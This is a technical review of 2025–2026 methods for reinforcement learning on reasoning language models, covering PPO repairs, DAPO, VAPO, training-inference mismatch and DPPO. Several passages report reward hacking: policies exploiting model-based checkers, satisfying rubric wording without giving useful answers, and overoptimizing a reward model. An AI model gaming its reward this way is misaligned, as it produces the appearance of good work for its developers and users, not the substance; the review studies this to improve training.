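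In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argued that most training runs are too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest and small on some mathematics problems.

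The formula for the ideal policy helps reconcile these findings. On a single question, a correct-or-wrong reward only shifts probability towards correct responses that the reference model could already write. But all questions share one network, so training on some questions can change the answers to others. Suppose a solution requires four steps and the base model takes each one 1% of the time. It would then find the whole solution once in 100 million attempts. If training on easier questions raises each step to 50%, the chance becomes about 6%. Whether this counts as a new ability or better selection depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

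### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about what the gains from some of this training show. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several different rewards and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. The wrong-label and random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

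A random reward carries no information about the response, so the expected policy gradient is zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline has no effect. The researchers traced the gain to clipping, which treats probable and improbable tokens differently. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so it never reaches the upper limit, whereas a rare token soon does. On balance, the update strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved the model consistently. This Qwen model often reasoned by writing out Python code, and its responses were more accurate when it did. Training raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%.

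*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered a different explanation, that the Qwen model had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest word for word in more than half of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Both papers imply that a Qwen model's gain on familiar benchmarks is weak evidence for a new algorithm or reward unless the researchers also test a random reward or another model family.

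### Between a checker and a reward model

For many useful tasks, a simple program can't check an answer by matching it to a reference, and such matching is unreliable even in mathematics. One alternative is to train a model to compare the answers. *xVerify* (2025) trained such checkers on answers labeled by GPT-4o and human annotators. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, judged answers more accurately than every method it was compared with except GPT-4o, and larger versions also beat GPT-4o. DeepSeek similarly selected training examples for R1 by giving its V3 model the question, the reference answer and the response to judge.

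Comparing an answer with a reference is easier for a model than judging quality unaided, but a policy can still exploit a model used this way. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy found patterns that some of these checkers wrongly accepted, and checkers fine-tuned for the task were especially vulnerable. As with reward models, accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well a checker resists exploitation.

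Rubrics extend checking to open-ended tasks. A rubric divides the judgment of a response into separate questions, each with a weight $w_j$, and a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$). The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. A response that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training with rubrics improved results on a medical benchmark by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall rating from a model. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but a policy can still satisfy the rubric's wording without giving a useful answer, for instance by mentioning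 every item on the list.

Other researchers kept a general reward model but had it write an analysis before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describes a model trained to write its own criteria for each question, assess the responses against those criteria and then score the responses. Sampling several assessments and combining their scores improved accuracy. This method takes more computation than an ordinary reward model, which outputs a score after one pass over the text.

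Process reward models score individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses. Yang and colleagues describe the cost of labels as the main difficulty. Researchers first had people label the steps, and later estimated the labels by sampling new endings after each step and counting how often they succeeded. At least one comparison found these automatic labels worse than human ones.

Developers now commonly combine several kinds of reward in one training run. R1's final stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning questions and reward models for general ones, and added the language reward to both. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek kept rules for reasoning and agent tasks but scored general tasks with a reward model that writes out its judgment, using a separate rubric for each prompt. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot AI had the model compare its own responses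 against rubrics, and kept training this judge on tasks with checkable answers to update its standards as the policy changed.

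## 2025: long reasoning breaks the value model, and the first repairs

PPO's usual settings for language models came from training on summaries and chat replies. Researchers commonly set λ to 0.95 and started the value model as a copy of the reward model. In early 2025, a team at ByteDance used these settings to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to reason through competition mathematics. The responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME problems fell. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the value model and proposed two repairs. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Other groups got good results that year without a value model, or by using one only as a baseline, so it was unclear how useful the repairs were.

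### Two errors in the value model

The program that scored the responses checked only the final answer, so nothing in the scoring obviously favoured short ones. The researchers therefore looked at the advantages and found that they were more positive for tokens nearer the start of a response.

Yuan and colleagues blamed the practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off early. Used as a value model, its predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, whatever the policy writes. Suppose they rise by 0.01 per token early in a response while the true chance of success stays the same. Each one-step error is then 0.01 too high. At $\lambda=0.95$ the advantage adds up the equivalent of about 20 such errors, so the advantage of each early token is about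 0.2 too high. Later tokens, where the predictions have levelled off, don't get this boost. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this bias towards early tokens shortened the responses.

The second error comes from $\lambda$. In generalized advantage estimation, the weight of the final reward is multiplied by $\lambda$ for every token between it and the token receiving credit. At $\lambda=0.95$, the reward has a weight of 0.60 ten tokens before the end, 0.006 at 100 tokens and about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000.

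This decay also affects how the value model learns, because PPO code commonly sets the model's target to its old prediction plus the advantage. A thousand tokens before the end, the target consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions for later tokens. The reward first corrects predictions near the end, and later updates carry the correction backwards. At roughly 20 tokens per update, the correction would take about 500 updates to reach the start of a 10,000-token response. A shared network can spread it faster, but the policy is changing in the meantime.

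### Pretraining the value model and separating the two λs

Yuan and colleagues called their repaired method Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Its first repair, value pretraining, happens before the policy starts to learn. A fixed policy writes responses, and the value model trains on the rewards they actually receive until its loss and explained variance level off. The value model's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpreted the fast phase as learning the right range of values and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. That interpretation is uncertain, because the VinePPO experiments had shown that explained variance can be high even when a value model can hardly rank the next steps.

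The second repair uses one $\lambda$ for the value model's targets and another for the policy's advantages. Setting $\lambda=1$ for the targets trains the value model directly on the final reward at every prefix, however far away the reward is. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. Early tokens still receive almost no credit directly from the reward, but they can receive it through the value model's predictions, which now reflect the reward.

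Yuan and colleagues argue that mixing the two settings adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation shows this only for the prediction used as the baseline. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in later predictions still bias the update. Better targets reduce this bias by making the predictions more accurate.

The team tested the method with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. The table gives percentages of AIME problems solved:

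| | Single attempt | At least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO without separate λs | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 |

With the value model's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. VC-PPO without separate λs also scored 29.4%, which suggests that it used 1 for both networks. If so, the 12.5-point gap between the runs at 0.99 and 1 measures the harm from noise in the policy's advantages, and no run in the table isolates the harm from training the value model at 0.95.

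Accuracy also depended on the length of value pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspected that 150 steps caused overfitting.

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the 2024 AIME, while GRPO scored 38.9%. But GRPO scored slightly higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (49.4% against 48.8%), and the two were almost equal on Codeforces programming problems.

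### DAPO: improving GRPO without a value model

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, started from the same Qwen model but kept GRPO's group baseline. Their initial GRPO run reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own training of this model. The team, mostly from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, then added five changes one after another:

| | 2024 AIME accuracy |
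|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize very long responses gradually | 41% |
| Give every token in the batch equal weight | 42% |
| Replace prompts whose responses all score the same | 50% |

The raised limit addressed a problem known as entropy collapse, in which the policy's choices quickly become so predictable that some groups contain nearly identical responses. PPO's clipping range contributes to this because it holds back rare tokens much more than probable ones. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its gradient disappears. DAPO therefore sets the two ends of the range separately:

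$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A\big),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28.$$

If every round raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, going from 1% to at least 50% would take 22 rounds with the old limit and 16 with the new one. Yu and colleagues left the lower limit alone because widening it would let training push rare tokens' probabilities towards zero, which would also make the responses less varied. In their runs, the higher limit kept the policy's entropy up.

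The last change, dynamic sampling, deals with uninformative groups, in which every response is right or every response is wrong. These became more common as the policy improved. DAPO discards them and samples more prompts until it has a full batch of 512 with mixed results. If half the prompts give mixed results, the policy has to answer about 1,024 prompts to fill the batch. The team reports that training still reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps.

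Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain in the table, but that may depend on the task and on the changes already in place. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained models on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle and got the best results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which builds on DAPO, still uses both dynamic sampling and the higher clipping limit.

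DAPO's other changes concern length. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its own length, but DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight. This added only one point of accuracy but made training more stable and kept response length from growing unhealthily.

A response cut off at the length limit normally counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring such responses removed this noise from the reward and raised accuracy by six points. DAPO's final version instead applies a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 point at 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5.

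### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

In April 2025, ByteDance researchers combined VC-PPO's repairs with parts of DAPO. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, argued that no fixed $\lambda$ suits both short and long responses. They chose it so that the weights in the advantage formula add up to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

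With $\alpha=0.05$, the weights add up to 50 for a response of 1,000 tokens, which gives $\lambda=0.98$. For 10,000 tokens they add up to 500, and $\lambda$ is 0.998. The effect on the final reward is large near the end of a response, but not at the start:

| | Weight of the reward 100 tokens before the end | Weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, λ = 0.95 | 0.006 | $5\times10^{-23}$ |
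| 1,000 tokens, λ = 0.98 | 0.13 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| 10,000 tokens, λ = 0.998 | 0.82 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |

The weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length, which is practically zero for $\alpha=0.05$. Most of a long response therefore still depends on the value model for credit. In longer responses, the formula makes the advantage include more of what follows and rely less on predictions a few dozen tokens away. The value model itself trains with $\lambda=1$, as in VC-PPO.

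VAPO adopts DAPO's higher clipping limit and equal token weights. It also samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, instead of one response to each of 8,192, so the policy can learn from the contrast between good and bad answers to the same question. Finally, it adds a supervised fine-tuning term, with a weight of 0.1, for the policy's own correct responses, because correct answers to hard questions are rare and take a lot of sampling to find.

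VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for PPO with the usual settings. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Component removed | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λs | 33 |
| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal token weights | 53 |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

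Value pretraining is essential to this recipe, since the run without it collapsed as ordinary PPO had. The points lost by removing each component separately add up to more than twice VAPO's total gain over PPO, so the components depend on one another and the table doesn't show how much of the gain each one contributed. Small differences in score are also uncertain because the 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, but the paper gives only one score for each version with a component removed.

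VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO reflects more than the value model. VAPO also used a fine-tuning term that DAPO lacked, and without it VAPO scored 54, four points ahead of DAPO. VAPO matched DAPO's best score with 60% as many gradient updates, but it also had to train a second large network. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists the value model's accuracy and the interactions between VAPO's components among the unresolved issues.

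### Open-Reasoner-Zero: much simpler settings

PPO did not need all these repairs to work on long responses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=1$, the usual clipping range of 0.2 and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reported results slightly above DeepSeek's for that model:

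| | 2024 AIME | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's training | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but steps can differ in size. Each of theirs used 8,192 responses (64 for each of 128 prompts), while each step in DeepSeek's main R1-Zero run used 512 responses.

These settings avoid both errors that Yuan and colleagues identified. The value model started from the pretrained language model with a random output layer, so it did not inherit a reward model's low scores for unfinished text. With $\lambda=1$, the reward reaches every token at full strength, and a poor value prediction adds noise but no bias.

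Open-Reasoner-Zero took twelve gradient steps per batch on the value model but only one on the policy, so clipping had no effect. In practice, its "vanilla PPO" is close to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Raising the upper clipping limit would have changed nothing, but DAPO and VAPO took 16 steps per batch, so the limit could matter there.

Its success shows that PPO's collapse on long responses came from particular settings, not from the method itself. It is weaker evidence on whether a value model is worth training, because the value model served only as a baseline, and the average reward of the 64 responses to each prompt would also have been a good one. Hu and colleagues did not report a comparison with such a group baseline.

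Open-Reasoner-Zero learned faster and more steadily with $\lambda=1$ than with 0.95, while 1 was the worst policy setting in the VC-PPO tests. The results may differ because the VC-PPO tests changed only the policy's $\lambda$, whereas most PPO code also uses that setting to compute the value model's targets. If Open-Reasoner-Zero's code did this, its run at 0.95 suffered from the reward decay that VC-PPO's separate $\lambda$s prevent. Open-Reasoner-Zero's large batches would also have averaged out more of the noise that comes with $\lambda=1$.

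VAPO scored 60 and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48, which suggests that a more elaborate recipe can do better, although the two projects used different training data and settings. Removing either the length-dependent $\lambda$ or the higher clipping limit lowered VAPO's score to 45 or 46, so a group that adopts only some of its components might do no better than with the simple version.

### Asymmetric PPO: two small value models

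All of these versions of PPO still needed the memory and computation for a value model as large as the policy. InstructGPT had used a much smaller one in 2022, and *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, returned to that idea for reasoning models. It found that a value model with 0.6 billion parameters could help train a policy with 8 billion, though not as well as a full-sized one.

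Adding a second small value model and averaging the predictions hardly helped at first. Both models started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. The researchers then split the responses to each prompt equally between the two, so if a prompt has 32 responses, each model trains on 16. Both models still train on every prompt, but the different responses make their predictions differ enough for the average to be more useful.

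The method also uses the disagreement between the predictions. The policy update ignores the 20% of tokens where the predictions are closest, because Liu and colleagues assume that there is little left to learn from them. The entropy bonus skips the 20% where the predictions differ most, to avoid encouraging pointless variation in what are often adverbs and interjections that have little to do with the reasoning.

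Asymmetric PPO improved average accuracy over PPO with a full-sized value model by more than 6 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 points for 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. With two 4-billion-parameter value models, the 14-billion-parameter policy also beat GRPO by about 3 points. A single 1.7-billion-parameter value model worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for the 14-billion-parameter one, which needed two of that size. Larger value models gave better results, but using more than two brought no comparable gain.

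Peak memory fell by about 20% compared with ordinary PPO. Each training step was about 20 seconds faster, but steps took roughly 800 seconds, so training time fell by only 2–3%. The size of the value model doesn't affect how long it takes to generate the responses.

Some of the accuracy gains come from ignoring tokens rather than from better value estimates. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter policy, ignoring the tokens on which the value models agreed improved accuracy by about 6 points on its own. That test and the main experiments used each batch four times, and ignoring some tokens may help mainly by reducing overfitting to reused samples. The experiments used only Qwen3 models and few random seeds. They also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so it is unclear whether small value models remain accurate enough over the tens of thousands of tokens that reasoning models now generate,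 especially since studies in 2026 found that even full-sized value models miss many changes within a response.

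## 2025–2026: when samples are no longer fresh

PPO's probability ratio is reliable only if the software has the exact probability of each token under the policy that sampled it, and that policy is only a few updates old. By 2025, large training systems had dropped both conditions to generate long responses faster. The resulting errors are tiny for most tokens, but they can make a training run fail.

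### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Most large systems generate responses with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate program, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently. Computers round after each operation, so even the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first.

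Yao, Liu and colleagues reported in August 2025 that vLLM and FSDP could give the same token very different probabilities, 1 in one engine and 0 in the other. Such cases are rare. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the engines on a response from the open model Qwen3-8B and found close agreement on most tokens. But after "The problem states", vLLM continued with "that", while FSDP's most probable next token was a colon followed by a line break.

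Small differences between the trainer's and the inference engine's probabilities can still bias the update, because a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the samples come from the policy itself. Suppose the trainer gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the two cancel on average. If the inference engine samples A 60% of the time, the average derivative is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. When both answers have an advantage of +0.3, the average update should be zero, but it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which makes A more likely.

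In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this error the drift. It pulls the trained policy towards the engine's probabilities where the average advantage is positive, and pushes it away from them where the average is negative.

### Responses from older weights

Asynchronous training adds a second difference, because the engine generates responses with older weights than the trainer's. In a synchronous system, the trainer waits until the last response in the batch is finished, which wastes time when a few responses are much longer than the rest. Systems such as AReaL and PipelineRL avoid this wait by generating while the trainer updates the model. Some systems for training agents go further and use each response as soon as it finishes.

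Li and colleagues separate the two differences by asking the trainer for one more probability. Write $q$ for the probability that the engine gave a token when it sampled it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the trainer's probability at the weights the engine was using, and $\pi_\theta$ for the trainer's current probability. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy change}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{engine difference}}.$$

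If $q=0.50$, $\pi_{\text{old}}=0.45$ and $\pi_\theta=0.54$, training has raised the token's probability by a factor of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}=1.2$. The mismatch between engines contributes a factor of $\pi_{\text{old}}/q=0.9$, so the full ratio $\pi_\theta/q$ is 1.08. With a clipping range of 0.2, a ratio of 1.2 is at the upper limit, but 1.08 is well inside it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the engine difference stayed about the same size throughout training, but the policy change grew and reinforced itself. Outdated samples bias an update, and the biased update moves the policy further from the sampling weights, which makes the next update more biased.

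### Training runs that collapsed

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match FSDP's exactly, to isolate the harm caused by the difference between inference and training engines. The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither clipping nor old samples could affect it. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

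A second comparison used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with several updates per batch. Training code can get the ratio's denominator in two ways. It can have the trainer recompute the probability, or it can use the one that the engine recorded. With vLLM, both ways failed:

| | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed probabilities | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly 0 after step 1,665 |
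| vLLM, recorded probabilities | fell to about 0.4 |

Recomputing hides the engine difference because both probabilities in the ratio then come from the trainer. KL divergence estimates based on that ratio looked normal for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell. Using the recorded probability gives the right ratio, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model. An improvement in that version may not carry over to the engine. In a test over ten training steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

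*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities was a better warning sign, growing before every collapse in its experiments.

### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues proposed correcting the engine difference by multiplying each token's loss by $\pi_{\text{old}}/q$, up to a cap $C$:

$$L^{\text{TIS}}=\sum_t\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{q(a_t\mid s_t)},\,C\Big)\,L_t^{\text{PPO}}.$$

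In the example with two answers, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and B gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The weighted derivatives are 0.25 and −0.25, so the drift disappears. Without the cap, a token with a probability of 0.001 in the engine and 0.05 in the trainer would count 50 times as much as usual. Truncating weights at the cap reduces this noise but brings back some bias.

Within three weeks of the first report, at least five open training libraries had added the method. A later workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the method improved training at ordinary precision and kept it stable when the engine used much lower precision. In the VeXact study, the method worked best alongside a rule that discards a whole response when the total engine difference across its tokens is too large. The two together closely tracked the VeXact run, though the rule can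 also discard useful responses.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. Their runs with truncated weights collapsed earlier than the same runs without truncation. However, they capped the full ratio, which includes the policy change, while the VeXact experiments capped only the engine difference. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues did use a cap, but a looser one of 5 instead of 3.

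They suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explains why. The engines' disagreement looks roughly like a random shift in a token's log-odds, of similar size for rare and common tokens. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 0.99 to 0.996, a ratio of 1.006, but raises 0.001 to 0.0027, a ratio of 2.7. A fixed cap of 2 therefore truncates only the weights of less probable tokens. Killian caps the shift instead, which allows larger ratios for rare tokens, and reports less bias on tokens the model was unsure about.

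### Making the engines agree

Another approach reduces the rounding errors that cause the difference. Training commonly uses BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but few significant digits. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, a simple policy gradient with both engines in FP16 clearly outperformed every correction method tested in BF16.

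Many developers are moving towards lower precision, though, because it is faster. NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* describes GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the 8-bit format FP8. Accuracy was 61.6% when the training and inference engines both used BF16, 58.6% when only the inference engine used FP8, and 61.3% when both used FP8. In this experiment, matching the engines mattered more than the precision they used. Importance weights closed the remaining gap when both engines used FP8 but only narrowed it when the engines differed. On another model, however, truncated importance weights were enough to match BF16 accuracy even when only the inference engine used FP8.

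VeXact removes the difference by using the same model code as the trainer and fixing the order of every calculation. This makes it somewhat slower, because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch.

### Recording which experts each token used

Small rounding errors can have large effects in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score almost the same, rounding may lead the engine to use experts 2 and 7 where the trainer uses 2 and 5. The token then goes through different parameters, and this can happen at every layer.

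*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. The inference engine records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning.

The records for a 20,000-token response, in a model with 48 layers and 8 experts per token, contain about 7.7 million integers and take up 31 megabytes. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system of that name, found that R3 reduced the difference in log-probabilities by about 38%. R3 made each training step 32% slower in the widely used library verl, but only 1.9% slower in Relax, which moves the records in the background.

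Rewards in that test followed the same course with and without R3, so a smaller mismatch doesn't always improve training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents another training system, warns that R3 may help little in asynchronous training, where there are many other sources of mismatch. Its reference run for the large GLM-5.2 model doesn't use R3.

### How old can a sample be?

Li and colleagues compared corrections for engine differences and for old weights. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. In one set of runs, the inference engine used FP8 and the trainer did not. In the other, the engine kept its initial weights throughout. One of the corrections, score centering, calculates the drift at each prefix and subtracts it. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles, starting from 8.2%:

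| | FP8 engine | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples, matching precision | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Policy gradient without correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The corrections almost fully repaired the damage from FP8, but none came close to repairing the damage from old weights. The models were small and the test had only 64 puzzles, so the exact figures matter less than this contrast.

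Asynchronous systems therefore limit the age of their samples. A limit in training steps is only a rough guide, because the policy moves further per step at a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest using the effective sample size, which for $n$ samples with weights $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size is 1 when four samples have equal importance weights. It falls to 0.29 when the weights are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, because one sample has almost all the weight. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with importance sampling began to depart from on-policy training at step 11, when this number fell below one half. The paper's method sends the updated model weights to the generation engine at that point, which prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

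PPO scored zero in this test because it measured its ratio against the trainer's policy just before each batch, so clipping didn't account for how far the policy had moved from the engine's weights. The verl library supports a similar separation, with one policy for correcting the sampling and another for clipping, but Qi and colleagues argue against it. A stable run collapsed when they changed it to measure the limit from recomputed probabilities instead of the engine's. Using the engine's recorded probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they say takes about 25% of training compute.

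### DPPO: limiting how much probability moves

Qi and colleagues also criticize the ratio itself, because it depends so heavily on how probable the token was at the start. Suppose a good token rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, and a bad one falls from 0.90 to 0.75. PPO stops the first change and allows the second, although the second moves 750 times as much probability:

| | Rare token, positive advantage | Common token, negative advantage |
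|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | 0.90 to 0.75 |
| Ratio | 3 | 0.83 |
| PPO with a range of 0.2 | clips | does not clip |
| Probability moved | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence, this token against all others | 0.00009 | 0.072 |
| DPPO with a KL limit of 0.05 | allows | blocks |

Their replacement, Divergence PPO (DPPO), keeps PPO's rule that only updates moving further away can lose their gradient, but it measures the distance differently. It removes a token's gradient if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or the advantage is negative and the ratio below 1, and in addition

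$$D_t>\delta,\qquad D_t=\big|\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-q(a_t\mid s_t)\big|.$$

The limit $\delta$ is 0.15 or 0.2 in their experiments, so the common token in the table is exactly at the lower limit and would lose its gradient if its probability fell any further. The version with KL divergence is stricter in this case. Both versions treat all other tokens as one group, so they miss changes within it, but tracking the 20 most probable tokens separately gave similar results.

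The theory behind DPPO adapts the 2015 guarantee to text, where the original constant is infinite. For responses of up to $T$ tokens, the new policy's improvement is at least the surrogate's prediction minus

$$2R_{\max}T(T-1)D_{\max}^2,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\max}$ the largest share of probability that moves at any prefix. With 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and $D_{\max}=0.001$, the deduction is about 2, more than any possible gain. A limit of 0.15 is far outside what this guarantee covers, so the case for DPPO depends on its experiments.

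One experiment used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve at least occasionally, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. DPPO nearly did, while methods without a limit collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse and found that it was enough to block updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a bad response by 0.5 or more. At most 0.5% of updates did this.

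PPO's clipping mainly affected improbable tokens, including numbers and words such as "Wait" and "Thus" that often begin a new step of reasoning. Removing the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit also helped at first, but the policy's choices then became too predictable. DAPO's developers had raised only the upper limit because they feared this would happen.

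In five larger set-ups with Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper limit and reached higher AIME scores. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO without R3 beat the other methods with R3. The team that proposed DPPO reported these results, and other researchers have already suggested changes to the method. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, points out that DPPO applies the same limit at every position in a response.

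DPPO also raised scores from a learned reward model faster than GRPO. At step 150, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. Its reward then rose from 51 to 70 by step 450, but its AlpacaEval results got worse, a sign that it was overoptimizing the reward model.

### GSPO and CISPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, it is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

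$$s(\theta)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t(\theta)\Big)^{1/T}.$$

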